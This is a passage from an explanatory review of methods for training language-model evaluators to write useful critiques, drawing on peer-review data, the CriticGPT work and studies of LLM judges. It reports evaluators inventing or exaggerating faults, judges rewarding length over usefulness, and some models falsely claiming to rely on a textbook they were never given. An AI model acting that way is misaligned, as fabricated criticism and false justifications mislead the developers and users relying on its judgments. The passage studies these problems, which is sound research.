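Yu and colleagues also trained evaluators to write the critiques that a judge model liked best. Answering models given critiques from the Llama version reached only 60.8% on the same problems. When people compared the two Llama evaluators on 200 responses, they preferred RCO's critique in 38% of cases and the judge-trained evaluator's in 29.5%. For the revisions, they preferred RCO's in 47.5% of cases and the other's in 27%. The judge-trained evaluator often wrote more thorough critiques, but its suggestions were vaguer and it sometimes criticized things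 that weren't wrong.

### Learning from authors' replies

Peer review offers another way to test criticism. ICLR and some other conferences publish reviews and authors' replies, so researchers can see which criticisms the authors accepted.

Mun and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B wrote bland comments on research papers before fine-tuning, and they used authors' replies to reviewers to train it. They had GPT-4.1 read the discussions of about 19,000 submissions and label whether the authors agreed with each comment and whether they promised to act on it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on comments that met both conditions, then used direct preference optimization to teach it to prefer reviews with more accepted comments. It also learned to prefer real comments to versions the researchers had deliberately made generic, vague, inaccurate, trivial or rude.

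After training, the model wrote about six comments per paper instead of 21. In the author ratings described earlier, the share of valid comments rose from 41.5% to 58.1%, and average specificity rose from 2.89 to 3.50. Only the specificity gain was statistically significant. Gemini-3-flash still did better on both measures.

Authors' replies to peer reviews often show how to fix a problem that the reviewer only complained about. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used these replies to make training material. GPT-5.4 read each complaint together with the reply and rewrote it as a statement of the weakness and a suggestion of what to change, where and how. The result had to read like an original review and not mention the reply. People who checked 500 examples found 84.8% acceptable. Replies are still an imperfect guide to the quality of a review, because an author who wants a paper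 accepted has good reason to agree with the reviewer and promise a small change.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these examples and then trained it further with GRPO, using a separate rubric for each case. GPT-5.4 wrote each rubric after reading good critiques and several of the model's own attempts, so that the rubric could target the mistakes the model was making. Fine-tuning alone scored 62.8 for the overall quality of the model's suggestions, and adding GRPO with these rubrics raised the score to 73.4. GRPO with one rubric for all cases scored 61.0, no better than fine-tuning alone.

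GPT-5.4 also graded that comparison, so the result may be biased toward a model trained on its rubrics. Human evaluators, who provide a better check, preferred the trained model's suggestions to GPT-5.1's in 56.8% of comparisons, counting ties as half, but considered the two about equally accurate on technical points.

#### A trial with human reviewers

A model can also be used to prompt people to be more specific. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which a system of language models commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. The system prompted reviewers to clarify vague comments, pointed out apparent misunderstandings and flagged unprofessional remarks. Automated tests screened the feedback before reviewers saw it, and reviewers could ignore it.

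Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Reviewers randomly chosen to receive suggestions also had longer discussions with authors afterwards than those who weren't, which is good evidence that the suggestions had an effect. The 80-word average, however, covers only reviewers who chose to revise, and they may have been more diligent to begin with.

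This arrangement leaves the reviewer to decide whether a fault is real. The model generates a question, such as "which baseline is missing?", and someone who has read the paper has to answer it. When an evaluator is used in training, there is usually no reviewer to make that judgment.

### When evaluators invent faults

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that an evaluator under pressure to criticize may nitpick or make things up. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes this problem in CriticGPT, an OpenAI evaluator that looks for bugs in code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers used these examples to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

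The resulting evaluators caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless, so the pressure to criticize counteracted leniency. But they reported bugs that didn't exist more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

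The researchers could adjust this balance. They generated several critiques of the same code and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \alpha n,$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score for the critique and $n$ is the number of passages it marks as faulty. A larger $\alpha$ favors critiques that list more problems. This catches more real bugs but also produces more false alarms and trivial complaints. No value of $\alpha$ gives the benefit without the cost, so the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

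#### More recent measurements

Ma and colleagues tested their evaluator on 360 cases where they asked about a weakness that the paper under review didn't have. It correctly raised no fault in 78.3% of them. When the weakness was real, it offered a criticism 95.4% of the time. It outperformed the other systems they tested, even though its main training data contained only cases where a reviewer had found a fault.

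At those rates, the evaluator would still make many false criticisms in ordinary use. Suppose a developer asks about 100 possible weaknesses and ten are real. The evaluator would criticize nine or ten of the real ones and about 20 of the other 90, so two-thirds of its criticisms would be unfounded. If half of the weaknesses were real, 19% of its criticisms would be unfounded. An evaluator that works well on flawed drafts may therefore become much less reliable as the policy's answers contain fewer faults.

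Even criticism of real weaknesses can be wrong in its details. In a separate check of 175 cases from recent papers, 28% of the evaluator's outputs contained a technical error and 6.3% contained a severe one. The other systems did no better.

More worryingly, authors in Mun and colleagues' study sometimes rejected comments because their papers already contained what the comments asked for. They rejected 1.3% of human reviewers' comments for this reason, and between 4.6% and 24.2% of the models'. The highest figure must belong to the trained model, because it equals 15 of the 62 comments that authors rated for that model, and no whole number out of the other models' 65 comments gives the same percentage. Authors accepted another five of the trained model's comments as valid but also pointed to existing content that addressed them.

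Training had therefore made the comments more specific without ensuring that the model had read the paper properly. The comparison with human reviewers is rough, because it uses authors' public replies to reviewers, and authors may be more willing to dismiss a model's comments in a private study. But this difference can't explain why the trained model did worse than the other two models in the same study.

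#### Rewarding approval of good work

An evaluator that finds fault with everything is no better at telling good work from bad than one that praises everything. Developers can discourage invented faults by giving correct approval as much weight as correct criticism. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for web pages in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*. Their evaluator reads the page's code and predicts which of the user's requirements it meets, and browser tests then check those predictions. The reward, $D$, is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 1, which is the same measure used in the code generation experiments described earlier.

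Suppose a page meets ten requirements and fails two. An evaluator that approves all 12 is right on 83% of them, but $D$ is zero. If it rejects all 12, $D$ is also zero. If it finds both failures but wrongly rejects one of the other ten, $D$ is 0.9.

As in *Critique-RL*, training begins with this reward alone. After 15 steps, the researchers add a reward for how much the revised page improves on the original. The same model learns to write, criticize and revise pages. On a benchmark of working web pages, the full training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 30.2 to 41.5. That doesn't show how much the balanced reward contributed, because the model also became better at writing the original pages.

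The reward depends on knowing which requirements the page meets. For an essay or a research paper, developers would need people to confirm that some of the work has no fault of a given kind, as Ma and colleagues did for their 360 test cases, and then include such cases in training. Matching human critiques with $F_1$ is easier and also penalizes extra criticisms, but it penalizes the evaluator even for reporting a real fault that the human missed.

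#### Detail is a poor target

LLM judges can overrate detail, which is a problem for developers who use them to reward specific criticism. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) compared models' ratings of feedback with those of 321 high-school students in Japan. The students had answered biology questions and rated the feedback they received on six criteria, such as how easy it was to understand, using a scale of 1 to 3.

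GPT-5's rating differed from the students' average by at least a point in 65 cases, and it was higher every time. In 29 of those cases, the feedback was in the comprehensive style, one of six in the study, which was meant to cover everything the student needed to know. At least two of the six models tested overrated the feedback by this much in 92 cases. Comprehensive feedback accounted for 34 of them, more than twice as many as if the cases had been spread evenly across the styles. The models also overrated feedback that used arrows and other symbols to connect ideas. Some models justified their ratings by claiming that the feedback agreed with a textbook or the teacher's explanation, although the researchers had given them neither.

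An evaluator trained with such a judge would learn to write long, exhaustive comments whether or not they helped. The students' ratings are also limited, because they show which feedback the students found clear and useful, but a student can dislike a long explanation and still learn more from it.
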